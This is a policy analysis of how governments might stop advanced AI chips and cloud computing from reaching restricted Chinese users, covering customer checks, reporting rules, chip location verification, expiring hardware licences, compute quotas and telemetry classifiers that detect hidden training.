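A provider that wants the $6.5 million has a reason not to check a customer too closely, so Avellar and Grunewald propose independent audits of KYC. For each large customer, an accredited auditor or screening service would write a report in a standard format. The report would list the owners, the sites, the intended use, and any warning signs and how the seller resolved them, and would end with a risk rating. The seller would upload it to BIS, whose software would compare it with licences and shipment records and flag any customer above the threshold without a report. Officials would then read the high-risk cases.

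This comparison works well for chip sales, which leave export filings, but the provider may hold the only list of rental customers. An auditor of a cloud provider should therefore draw the sample from billing records, which should include customers who have no KYC file, since someone has to pay for the chips. A provider could hide the income too, but it would have to falsify its accounts.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both enhanced KYC and the audits as medium, meaning that they give real assurance but a sophisticated actor can evade them. They say enhanced KYC can screen buyers before a sale but cannot provide continuing monitoring. The documents describe the buyer at the time of the order, and the seller may never deal with the buyer again after delivery.

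This is less true of a cloud provider, which sends regular bills, can see where customers log in from, and can repeat the check whenever a contract is renewed. The 2024 proposal would have required a fresh check on any new beneficial owner added to an account. But if the Thai company gives its password to a laboratory in China, its directors and owners stay the same, so it would also pass a second check. To notice the change, the provider has to watch how the account is used.

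### What the banks' experience suggests

American banks file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which received about 4.6 million of them in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. In the previous year, they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19, about 25,600 reports led to an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this and related compliance work and spent about $2.4 billion a year on it.

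The institute's members would like lighter rules, and its measure understates the value of the reports because investigators can search old ones without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report and estimated that, between 2015 and 2018, 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors used reports filed under the bank secrecy law. The reports seem to be more useful for investigating existing cases than for alerting agencies to new ones.

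An archive would help prosecutors prove who was behind a front company, but would do less to stop a training run. A bank usually has 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious activity. INF Tech's chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in less time than that, so reports on cloud customers would have to arrive within days to be much help in preventing such a run.

Some of the banks' wasted effort is unavoidable when offenders are rare. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers are fronts, and that its check flags 80% of fronts and 2% of honest customers. It will flag 8 fronts and about 200 honest customers, so only 4% of the flagged customers are fronts. If the provider checks only its 100 largest customers, and 5 of them are fronts, the same check will flag 4 fronts and about 2 honest customers, so two thirds of the flagged customers are fronts. These numbers are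 invented, and the improvement depends on fronts being more common among large customers, which is likely if they exist to train advanced models. This improvement is a good reason to prefer a threshold like Egan and Heim's to the 2024 proposal's checks on every foreign account.

### Voluntary or compulsory reports

An American cloud provider that reports a suspicious customer to the government may currently be breaking the law. Providers generally may not disclose customers' records to the government, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). It announces the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. The House referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee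 on 30 June 2026.

There has been some confusion about whether the bill makes customer checks compulsory. John Moolenaar, its co-sponsor, said it would "require" providers to verify their users, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also described compulsory KYC rules. The bill's official title includes the phrase "exceptions for notifications", which fits the voluntary version. Compulsory checks did appear in Gottheimer's earlier draft from January, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026).

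| | 2024 proposed rule | January 2026 draft bill | Cloud Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | Compulsory | Compulsory | Not required |
| Reports | Compulsory, on large training runs | Compulsory, on use by certain foreign entities | Voluntary, on suspected misuse |
| Who receives them | Commerce Department | Intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency | Commerce Department |

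Voluntary reporting would be quick to introduce, and providers would probably report only serious suspicions. But they would have little reason to report. At $5 per chip-hour, a rental the size of INF Tech's brings in about $100 million a year, and a provider that reports such a customer may lose that revenue to a competitor that doesn't. Large companies with government contracts might report anyway, but careless providers, whose customers most need scrutiny, would not.

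A compulsory scheme holds competing providers to the same rules. It also encourages them to report too much, since a provider can be penalized for a missing report but not for a useless one. The January draft would have made this worse, because the duty to report depended on who the customer was, whether or not it had done anything suspicious. A provider would have had to report a Chinese retailer that rented servers for its online shop. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have cut off customers only for malicious cyber activity, so a Chinese laboratory that was only training a language model would have been reported but kept its account.

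The better rule would probably require providers to report suspicious customers above a high threshold and allow reports below it. In both cases, providers would need legal protection for honest mistakes, as banks have.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

Customers may not want a cloud provider to pass information about them to the American government. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of the necessary data for billing and other purposes, and can classify work without reading its content. This addresses concerns about what the provider sees, but a start-up that doesn't mind Amazon knowing how many chips it rents may still object to the Commerce Department knowing. How much this matters depends on the threshold. A scheme for customers who rent hundreds of chips affects companies with lawyers, whereas the 2024 proposal would have affected a student in Nairobi who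 tried out a free server.

Foreign privacy law also complicates these checks. When the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2021, some respondents wanted assurance that the checks would comply with European data protection rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the information was either not protected or exempt, but European regulators might dispute this.

Most of the respondents also worried about cost. Experience with banks suggests that it would be proportionally highest for small providers. In the Government Accountability Office's sample of 11 banks, complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The 2024 proposal would have let American resellers adopt their supplier's identification programme, saving them the cost of designing one but not of running the checks.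 A high threshold helps small providers more, because a provider with 200 chips, for example, cannot have a customer who reaches a threshold of 300.

Some respondents predicted that the government's proposed power to restrict accounts would drive customers to foreign providers, and identity checks could have the same effect. Heim and colleagues accept that customers could move and say that the success of their scheme depends on other countries joining it. For Chinese companies that rent a lot of computing power, the November rule has already removed much of the advantage of moving. A French or Brazilian customer that dislikes paperwork can still go elsewhere, but few such customers would have any paperwork to avoid if there were a threshold.

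### Shell companies and split orders

Some respondents in 2021 were too pessimistic in thinking the checks would be useless because malicious users know how to get past them. A three-week-old shell company is cheap, but one with real staff, customers and accounts takes years to build or a lot of money to buy. Avellar and Grunewald claim more modestly that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more costly.

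A front company's payments may be harder to disguise than its ownership. It needs $6.5 million to rent 300 chips, and the 2024 proposal would have required providers to record the means and source of payment. Those records might show a provider who funds the company even when corporate filings don't reveal its owner. If the money comes through a bank, the bank also has a duty to identify the company.

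A customer can also stay below any threshold by spreading its work among providers. Similarly, because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, people who want to avoid a report make several smaller deposits. American law makes this an offence in itself, and also lets banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar platform for cloud providers. But competitors that share customer information may violate antitrust law, and Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. The platform would immediately reveal the total if INF Tech split its rental among seven providers under its own name. If it ordered through seven shell companies instead, the platform would show seven apparently unrelated customers, unless the providers also compared beneficial owners or sources of payment.

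## Checks built into the chip: location and expiring licences

Customers can falsify the documents used in identity checks. Attestation is harder to fake because it relies on a secret key inside each chip. Engineers have proposed using attestation to estimate a chip's location. A more ambitious proposal would make the chip stop or slow down unless somebody regularly renewed its licence.

### From a delay to a distance

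The location check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways, so

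maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip 5 milliseconds after sending a request. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be 750 km. The island of Hainan, at the southern end of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

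The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip need time to process the message, so a slow reply proves little. A chip that replies after 40 milliseconds could be up to 4,000 km away, in Shenzhen or Shanghai, but it could also be in Singapore on a congested network. The check can show that a chip is roughly where it should be much more easily than it can show that somebody has moved it.

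One server also gives only a rough location. The 500 km circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the chip could be in any of three countries. If the chip also replied to a second server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, it would be within 100 km of that city, and almost certainly in Malaysia. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, but good enough to distinguish either from China.

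### What it costs and when it works

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. They put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while Megaspeed's chips cost roughly $34,000 each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same underlying study, by Brass and Aarne, for a lower total of under $1 million over several years. Both estimates are far below the $450 million that BIS has requested for a single year.

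People can manipulate the measured delays. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register that ties each chip to a specific location and a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. They still rate the check as highly effective. It is the only location check with that rating that they consider non-invasive, since nobody has to enter the building or remove a chip.

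The check doesn't work until somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network. In the Super Micro case, it would have shown nothing while the servers were in transit, and afterwards only that they had not come online where they should have. It would also show nothing for the roughly 600,000 chips reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, which may be offline for a lawful reason. BIS would therefore need a rule for how long a newly exported chip may stay offline before an inspector goes to look for it.

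### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, and Nvidia combines this data with signal delays to estimate where the chips are. Customers could decline it at first. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

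Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool became less voluntary in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no start date. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Other customers can apparently still decline, including American providers and perhaps Indosat, which isn't a neocloud.

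Nvidia's location-tracking software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the software covers roughly half a percent.

A provider can use the tool to prove the identity and location of its chips in a BIS audit, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia, ulusal güvenlik ve ihracat kontrollerine uyum programlarını genişletiyor*. This would have made the alleged deception in the Super Micro case much harder, because a dummy server with a copied label has no key to sign with. But Nvidia sets the requirement and runs the system, and it has a reason to be lenient because it earns money from the customers it would have to report. A legal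 obligation would reduce this problem, particularly if BIS received the results directly.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require the commerce secretary to mandate location verification for exported advanced chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect.

That wording leaves the secretary a good deal of choice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes three possible methods under the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself. The last is the strictest and would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. Accepting a company's written statement would add little to the paperwork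 that exporters already file, but requiring signals would extend something like Fleet Intelligence to every exported chip the law covers.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. However, Nvidia has decided to require location software from its own customers, which makes the claim of infeasibility much weaker. The requirements are still partly untested, because nobody has published a trial against people seriously trying to deceive the system.

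After the House committee's vote in March, the bill still had to pass the Senate. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and other chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to hold final votes.

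### Licences that run out

A location check can alert BIS to a possible problem, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Under a hardware-enforced operating licence, the chip would run only while it held a valid, time-limited permission, so a regulator could stop it by declining to renew that permission.

Ansari describes a design by Petrie that would place thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To restore the allowance, the block produces a random number, the regulator signs a permission that includes that number, and the block checks the signature against a key built in at the factory. If the allowance reaches zero, the block switches off that circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

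The blocks take up little space. Each needs at most about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. A milder scheme from the research organisation RAND would slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expired. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would then have the computing power of 100. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the commercial idea behind this is not new.

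BIS decides on an export licence once, before shipment. If the chip needed a new permission every month, BIS would make 60 decisions over five years, and each could reflect what BIS had learned since the last. Monthly permission would still be an ex ante control, but it would come before each month of use.

Megaspeed shows what this could change. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 of its chips could have performed about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the 517 days between the inspection and the Entity List filing. If BIS had decided to stop them on the day of the inspection and the licences had lasted 30 days, they could have performed at most

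10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

before the last one expired, about a seventeenth as much.

But BIS did not decide on that day, and the reported disagreement inside the government lasted for more than a year. Whether the chips keep running during such a disagreement depends on the default. If an official has to approve each renewal, the chips stop while the departments argue. If renewal is automatic unless somebody objects, the chips keep running, and 17 months of delay would have had the same result as before. A regulator responsible for millions of chips would face strong pressure to make renewal automatic.

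Shorter licences limit the computing that a customer can do after BIS loses trust in it, but they also create more chances for an honest customer to lose service by mistake. Suppose that each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing because of a technical fault. Over five years, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 6%

with monthly licences and

1 − 0.999^260 ≈ 23%

with weekly ones. A grace period would prevent most of these failures, but a forbidden customer would get the same extra time.

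Licences could also make up for the location check's inability to show why a chip is not responding. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", which disables a chip if it cannot verify its location. A chip in a crate would still not respond, but it could do little computing once its allowance ran out, so BIS would have less need to find out why.

### How close the technology is

Ansari rated these mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-level scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

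| Mechanism | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| Location from signal delay, using software | Near-term |
| Location with strongly tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Licences based on security features in current chips | Near-term |
| Licences that could withstand a hostile state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Off switches spread across the chip | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling a chip remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

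Nvidia has since put location software into use, so the first rating now looks cautious. Licences are further away. Ansari cites an estimate that the more demanding mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

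This delay matters because the mechanisms depend on a few manufacturers building them into nearly all advanced chips. Ansari argues that chip production may stay this concentrated only for about as long as the mechanisms would take to develop. If a Chinese manufacturer could by then export competitive chips without licences, buyers who disliked the American chips could buy those instead.

### Would it make chips less secure?

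Nvidia has strongly opposed anything that could disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 it argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in. It said, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

This objection hardly applies to the location check, which needs only a signed reply. The H100 already has the necessary security features for ordinary commercial reasons, and the check gives nobody the power to stop the chip. The objection is much stronger for licences. Ansari recounts that researchers repeatedly found serious flaws in SGX, a protected area of Intel's processors designed specifically to be secure. A similar flaw in a licensing system could let a hostile state shut down computers in hospitals and banks, or let a smuggler keep forbidden chips running.

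Supporters reply that the mechanism need not be secret. In a related design, Petrie and colleagues recommend security components with published blueprints, so that outside experts can look for mistakes. Publishing the blueprints answers the part of Nvidia's objection about secrecy, and it would probably lead to better designs. But experts can still miss flaws, and the manufacturer cannot fix a flaw in the circuitry itself with a software update.

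### An off switch in foreign hands

Few governments would want their hospitals, banks or armed forces to depend on chips that the US government could turn off. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, ahead of any technical one, because remote disabling would give whoever controlled it leverage over everyone else. The US could promise to disable only smuggled chips, but other governments have seen the H200 go from banned to permitted and would have reason to doubt that the promise would last.

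One proposed answer is to share control, so that a licence needs the approval of all or most members of a group of governments. If all of five governments had to approve every renewal, any one of them could stop a chip by refusing, so the buyer would depend on five governments instead of one. If three of the five were enough, no single government, including the United States, could stop the chip. That would protect the buyer, but the licence would lose much of its usefulness for US export controls. Shared control therefore seems better suited to an international agreement than to a national rule. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

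Governments may find location checks easier to accept than kill switches or licences. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a register of chip locations, four included kill switches, and three included licences enforced by firmware.

### Buyers' trust and chips already sold

Opponents of the Chip Security Act, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, fear that it would reduce American companies' exports. Three firms that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, replied in a letter to Congress that better verification would increase sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The firms acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill.

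Both sides could be right about different products. A provider in Malaysia now has to wait for a licence to buy advanced chips, and might willingly accept a location check in exchange for a faster decision. It has much less to gain from a chip that somebody else can disable. Nvidia evidently expects its smaller foreign customers to accept the check, though they may have no choice because they have so few alternatives.

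Neither mechanism does much about chips that people have already smuggled. A manufacturer could add the location check to an H100 with a firmware update, but the owner of a smuggled H100 would have good reason not to install it. Older chips often lack the necessary security features, and Petrie's security blocks cannot be added to a finished chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies that have no reason to announce their purchases, but a register that began today would still lack records of many existing chips.

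Old chips matter less each year as faster ones replace them, but this happens slowly. A Blackwell chip smuggled in 2026 could still be useful in 2030. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that measurements outside the chip, such as its power use and network traffic, might cover chips without built-in security, although they leave open whether this would work in every case. It would also require access to the building, which a smuggler will not give.

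### The person at the other end

When INF Tech rented its 2,300 chips, they were all in Jakarta, where Indosat had said they would be. A server in Jakarta could have challenged each chip every minute and received a correct reply within a millisecond or two. BIS could have used these replies to confirm the chips' location, but not to find out that INF Tech was renting them.

Expiring licences would help more, because they would give BIS leverage over providers that do not plan to buy more chips. At present, a provider that ignores the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals mainly risks losing future supply. If its chips needed monthly permission to run, BIS could end the rental within weeks. It could even stop only the chips the forbidden customer was using, if the provider could not move that customer to others.

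BIS would still have to find out about the customer first. The security blocks in Petrie's design check whether a permission is valid but not who sent the work, so a regulator that did not know about a Chinese tenant would renew the licence as usual. Somebody has to check each user and each job when the provider grants access if the customer's identity is to be acted on.

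## Compute quotas and continuous control of access

Every user of a rented chip has to go through the cloud provider's access system. *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* (Kim, 2026) proposes making access the main object of export control. ChangHee Kim is a trade compliance specialist, and the Korea Economic Institute, a Washington think tank, published the paper in July 2026.

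The proposal combines compute quotas with Zero Trust, a principle from computer security. A quota would limit the total computing that an actor may use over a period. Under Zero Trust, the data centre would check every request for access, whoever makes it, and grant only the privileges that the task needs.

Kim compares two organisations with 100 H100s each. One experiments for two days, and the other trains models almost every day for six months. If the chips run at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the first uses about 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP and the second about 6.3 × 10^23. An export licence would describe both organisations in the same way, even though the second uses roughly 90 times as much compute.

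Kim thinks the second organisation could rapidly build "strategic-level" AI. That is an exaggeration, since its total compute is only about a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Kim accepts, however, that compute is an imperfect measure of capability, which also depends on data, engineers and model design.

Data protection law offers a precedent for treating remote access as a transfer abroad. European and South Korean regulators generally do so when someone in another country can view personal data, even if the server never moves. The analogy is imperfect because one look at a file may reveal its contents, whereas a minute on a powerful chip achieves very little. The amount of use matters much more for chips, which is a good argument for a quota.

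### One request, from login to decision

Suppose a scientist at a public research institute in Seoul wants 64 H100s for three days at a data centre in Texas. Her project has a quota of 50,000 chip-hours a month and has already used 44,000.

When a user logs in, the system verifies her identity and reads her account's attributes. Kim suggests using nationality, affiliation and project purpose. The system then checks her request against the rules for accounts with those attributes. One of Kim's sample rules would bar users of certain nationalities from training functions on high-end clusters, and another would give allied public research projects a monthly quota of chip-hours.

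Her job needs 64 × 72 = 4,608 chip-hours, which would bring the project to 48,608. That is within the quota, so the system grants her the 64 chips for that job and records her use as it happens. If the provider has set an alert at 90% of the quota, its compliance staff receive it after about 16 hours, while the job continues. If she later asks for the same chips for another 24 hours, the system refuses, because only 1,392 chip-hours remain.

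| What the system finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Permitted account and project, enough quota | Grant |
| Use passes a warning level | Alert, and the job continues |
| Use is unusual and staff need time to look at it | Throttling: the job runs more slowly |
| Quota exhausted, or a function the account may not use | Refusal, or an automatic block |

Kim mentions alerts and automatic blocks but not throttling, which a provider could add as a milder step. Kim would also keep export licences and build their terms into the access software. Officials would still be slow to set the rules, but the software would apply them to each request in a fraction of a second, which is fast enough for ex ante control of a weekend rental.

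Nationality is a poor basis for such rules. INF Tech's founder is an American citizen, while many Chinese citizens work for American and South Korean companies. The November 2026 rule is instead based on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, which fits the purpose better. Either way, the software can only apply the attributes that somebody has entered. An employee of a well-disguised front company would pass every check, so Zero Trust still depends on the provider first establishing who the customer is.

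Kim would reserve the strictest checks for sensitive models, high-end training and defence-related work, and rely more on later audits for low-risk research among trusted institutions in allied countries. That seems reasonable for the scientist in Seoul. Her institute will still exist when the auditor arrives, and it has a reputation and a public budget to lose, which a six-month-old trading company may not have.

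### What the November rule has overtaken

According to the Korea Economic Institute's summary of the paper, neither American nor South Korean export control law explicitly covers sustained remote use of chips. This is no longer fully true of the United States, which now requires a licence for rentals of more than 12 million TPP abroad to Chinese companies.

Kim also warned that a licensed data centre could later supply one actor with far more computing than expected, and that governments had limited means to detect or manage the change. Such cases are as hard to detect as before, but BIS can now manage some of them because a provider that starts to exceed the threshold for Chinese customers needs a new licence.

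Much of Kim's criticism still holds. BIS counts the capacity available to a customer, but nobody tracks what the customer does with it over a year. The November rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, so it does not resolve one of Kim's main examples, in which a South Korean engineer uses an American data centre from abroad and may fall under both countries' rules or neither.

TPP measures only speed, so the institute's summary is mistaken in saying that the AI Diffusion Rule's TPP limits reflect the importance of cumulative computing. Tang and Tran described restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how much computing customers accumulate and how they use it. By that description, the November rule makes only half of the shift.

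### Staying under the limit all year

The November threshold allows a Chinese company to rent 758 H100s without a licence. At 40% utilisation, they perform

758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

in a year. That is nearly three times the computing behind DeepSeek's V3. It is also close to 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", as Ansari explains. The customer reaches this total without exceeding the capacity limit on a single day.

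Under an annual quota of 10^24 FLOP, the same customer would have to stop after 38 days. But a university could use 7,580 H100s for three days, ten times the number that the capacity threshold allows, because the total would be only 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A quota is therefore looser than a capacity threshold for customers with occasional large needs and stricter for those who compute continuously.

Capacity limits and quotas on total computing overlap more than Kim suggests. A capacity limit also limits the yearly total, since 758 H100s running at full speed can perform only about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A quota would add most for rentals above the threshold. Once BIS has licensed a rental of several thousand chips, the November threshold no longer restrains the customer, and only a condition in the licence could limit the customer's total computing.

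### Reconstructing the total

Enforcing a quota requires measuring how much compute each customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald propose a compute provisioning audit for this. The provider collects its bills, usage records, and allocation logs, which show which chips each customer had and when. It calculates the total FLOP of each job, adds up each customer's jobs, checks the result against the chip-hours it billed, and reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

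Suppose a cloud provider's logs show two jobs for one customer. In the first, 500 H100s ran for 30 days at 45% utilisation, which comes to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In the second, 200 H100s ran for 60 days, but the provider did not record utilisation, so it assumes 40% and gets 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Together, the jobs used 648,000 chip-hours and performed about 10^24 FLOP. If the customer paid for 720,000 chip-hours, the logs are missing 72,000 of them, or about another 10^23 FLOP.

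The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the second job ran at 60%, it did 50% more computing than estimated. Records of power use can reduce this uncertainty. The auditor also needs to know which number format the customer used, because it affects the chips' peak speed. A quota in chip-hours would avoid these estimates, though an hour on a new chip would have to count for more than an hour on an old one.

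Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium. Because it requires commercially sensitive records, they suggest limiting it to heavy users in places with a high risk of forbidden uses.

The bigger weakness is delay. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would exhaust a quota of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days. With half-yearly reporting, the company could use 33 times its quota before a report showed the overuse.

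With live metering, a provider would keep a running total of each customer's compute use and act on it immediately. Ansari describes Egan and Heim's suggestion that providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at code or data. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they could introduce chip-hour quotas soon.

Counting operations inside the chip is harder. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the chip would need to meter clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The H100 has counters for its operations, but Ansari writes that engineers designed them for debugging and that they are poorly protected against falsification. Ansari lists secure on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

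### Telling training from other work

A quota applies equally to a hospital that analyses scans and a laboratory that trains a model for cyberattacks. A government might want to limit training while leaving inference, the running of finished models, mostly unrestricted. The provider would then have to distinguish between the two, preferably without reading its customers' data.

The physical differences between training a model and running it are large enough to make this plausible. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as running a finished model on it, because the chip must also calculate how to change the model's weights. Applying those changes leaves a recognisable trace in the chip's power use.

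In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, could reveal hidden training. They took each reading once a second on nine chip models. Their 1,404 runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering, and in 421 of them they disguised training as something else. They taught a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to recognise training from 30-second stretches of these readings.

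On runs excluded from its training data, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when the classifier had not been trained on that kind. But it detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips together, which matters more because nobody trains a leading model on one chip. Two months earlier, Ansari had written that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

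Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models in training and inference, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Disguising training reduced its speed by between 28% and 69%, so anyone hiding it would need more chips or more time.

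The evidence from the probe comes from a single H200, and an auditor would need physical access to install the probe. Testing it on a working cluster is an obvious next step.

Neither method can separate permitted from forbidden purposes. A model that designs medicines and one that designs poisons may look the same in training. BIS could not use these classifiers to check whether ByteDance was using its exemption properly, because training a video recommender is also training. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove what it ran without revealing its data, but as of April 2026, Ansari considered it better suited to tasks on a single chip than to large training runs.

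### False alarms and wrongful cut-offs

An error rate of 3% sounds low, but continuous monitoring gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. Suppose a provider rents out 1,000 chips for inference only, and customers secretly use ten of them for training. Each day has 2,880 stretches of 30 seconds. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the provider would receive

10 × 2,880 × 0.989 ≈ 28,500 correct alarms and

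990 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 87,200 false ones.

Three out of four alarms would be false. If the software blocked each chip at its first alarm, and the errors were independent, it would block about 98% of the honestly used chips within an hour.

The provider can judge much more accurately by waiting for repeated alarms. In an hour of 120 checks, a chip used honestly would produce about 4 alarms, and one used for training about 119. If the errors were independent, a provider that acted only on more than 60 alarms would hardly ever accuse an honest customer. But the errors are probably correlated, because an unusual but lawful program may resemble training for as long as it runs. The provider could also make the classifier less likely to raise an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

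It therefore seems wise to have a classifier raise alerts and a person decide whether to block access. A quota is better suited to automatic blocking because checking it takes only arithmetic, and the customer can tell when the limit is near. But mistakes in the records would sometimes block the wrong customer. At $5 per chip-hour, one lost day on a rental the size of INF Tech's is worth $276,000. A developer can usually resume training from a saved copy, but a hospital may need its model immediately. Any such scheme needs a quick appeals process and a rule about who pays for errors.

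### Customers with several providers

If a customer splits its rental among several providers, a quota limits it only if somebody adds up the totals.

Avellar and Grunewald's platform for sharing information among providers could track a customer's quota across them, but half-yearly or even daily updates would be too slow. Suppose a customer with 10,000 chip-hours left asks three providers for 8,000 each at the same moment. Each provider sees that enough hours remain and agrees, so the customer gets 24,000. To prevent this, a central register would have to reserve the hours before any provider granted access, much as a bank sets money aside when a customer pays by card.

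The register would work only for providers that joined it. It would also miss computing on the customer's own machines, which Ansari identifies as a gap in all monitoring based on cloud records. A Chinese company could use its full quota abroad and then continue the work on chips in Shanghai, whether or not it bought them lawfully.

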